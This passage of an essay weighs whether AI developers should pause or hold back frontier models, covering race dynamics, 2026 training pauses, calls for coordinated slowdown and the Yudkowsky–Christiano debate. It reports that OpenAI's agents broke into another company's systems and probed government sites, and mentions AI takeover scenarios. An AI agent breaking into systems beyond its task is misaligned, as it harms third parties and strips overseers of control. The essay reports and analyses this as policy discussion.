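The effect of a delay on a company's lead helps explain the change. A company with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, but a company level with its rival falls behind as soon as it stops. However, if two level companies both adopt the new policy, neither will pause, even if each would gladly pause if the other did. The old pledge didn't have this problem, but a pledge does little good if the company abandons it under pressure.

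Companies did pause some work in 2026, but for a different reason. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused nearly all training and use of its most capable models with tools, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

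These pauses show that a leading company can stop without a law or a treaty, even during a race. But each company was responding to a loss of control over its own models. The August pause lasted two weeks, only about an eighth of a four-month lead, so it sacrificed little. The pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a year because of what a stronger model might do.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something closer to a joint slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and then to coordinate how fast they advance. He also asked governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators don't slow development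 by themselves, but they could check whether a company was keeping to an agreement. Companies are unlikely to trust an agreement without such checks.

Other important people were less willing. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose AI lab is the rival in Yudkowsky's example, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He also pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, so his position was far from the open contempt that Yudkowsky complained of in 2022. President Trump said at the end of September that he would never "stifle" AI. An agreement without Meta or the American government might still be worthwhile, but its L would then be Meta's lag, and Meta is not years behind.

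### Whether one developer should hold back

The first argument for holding back alone is that it gains time. A few months matter little if nobody uses them, but Glasswing's partners used theirs, and Firefox users are safer as a result. Restraint can also set a precedent. OpenAI later limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking skills. In mid-October it used an unreleased model to find large numbers of flaws in Linux, and Hackaday reports that it is working with Linux's developers to repair them, starting with the most critical. That closely resembles what Anthropic did in April. OpenAI may have done all this because of government pressure or its own incidents, so we can't attribute it entirely to Anthropic's example. But Anthropic did show that a company can restrict its best model and still do well commercially.

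A company that stops building stronger models also stops adding to the race, but Anthropic didn't stop during Glasswing. It kept training better models throughout and released Mythos 5 two months later.

But a company that stops alone may only change who builds powerful AI first. Yudkowsky thinks this hardly matters unless the first developer can align its AI and use it for a pivotal act, since otherwise everybody dies a few months later anyway. Christiano thinks a careful leader can do more, because its AI can contribute to alignment research and defence before anyone has a system that could take over. If he is right, when a careful company drops out, the world loses those contributions and the lead passes to someone who may care less. Companies have an interest in believing this, which is a reason to ask what they have done with the lead.

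Limiting the release of Mythos Preview did little harm because the defenders who needed the model most could still use it, and the limit gave them a head start of at least a month. Stopping development would have gained at most a few more months unless other developers stopped too, and it would have left defenders with weaker models. Judging by how many flaws businesses patched with Opus 4.7, going without Mythos Preview might have been less of a loss than Anthropic suggested in its announcements.
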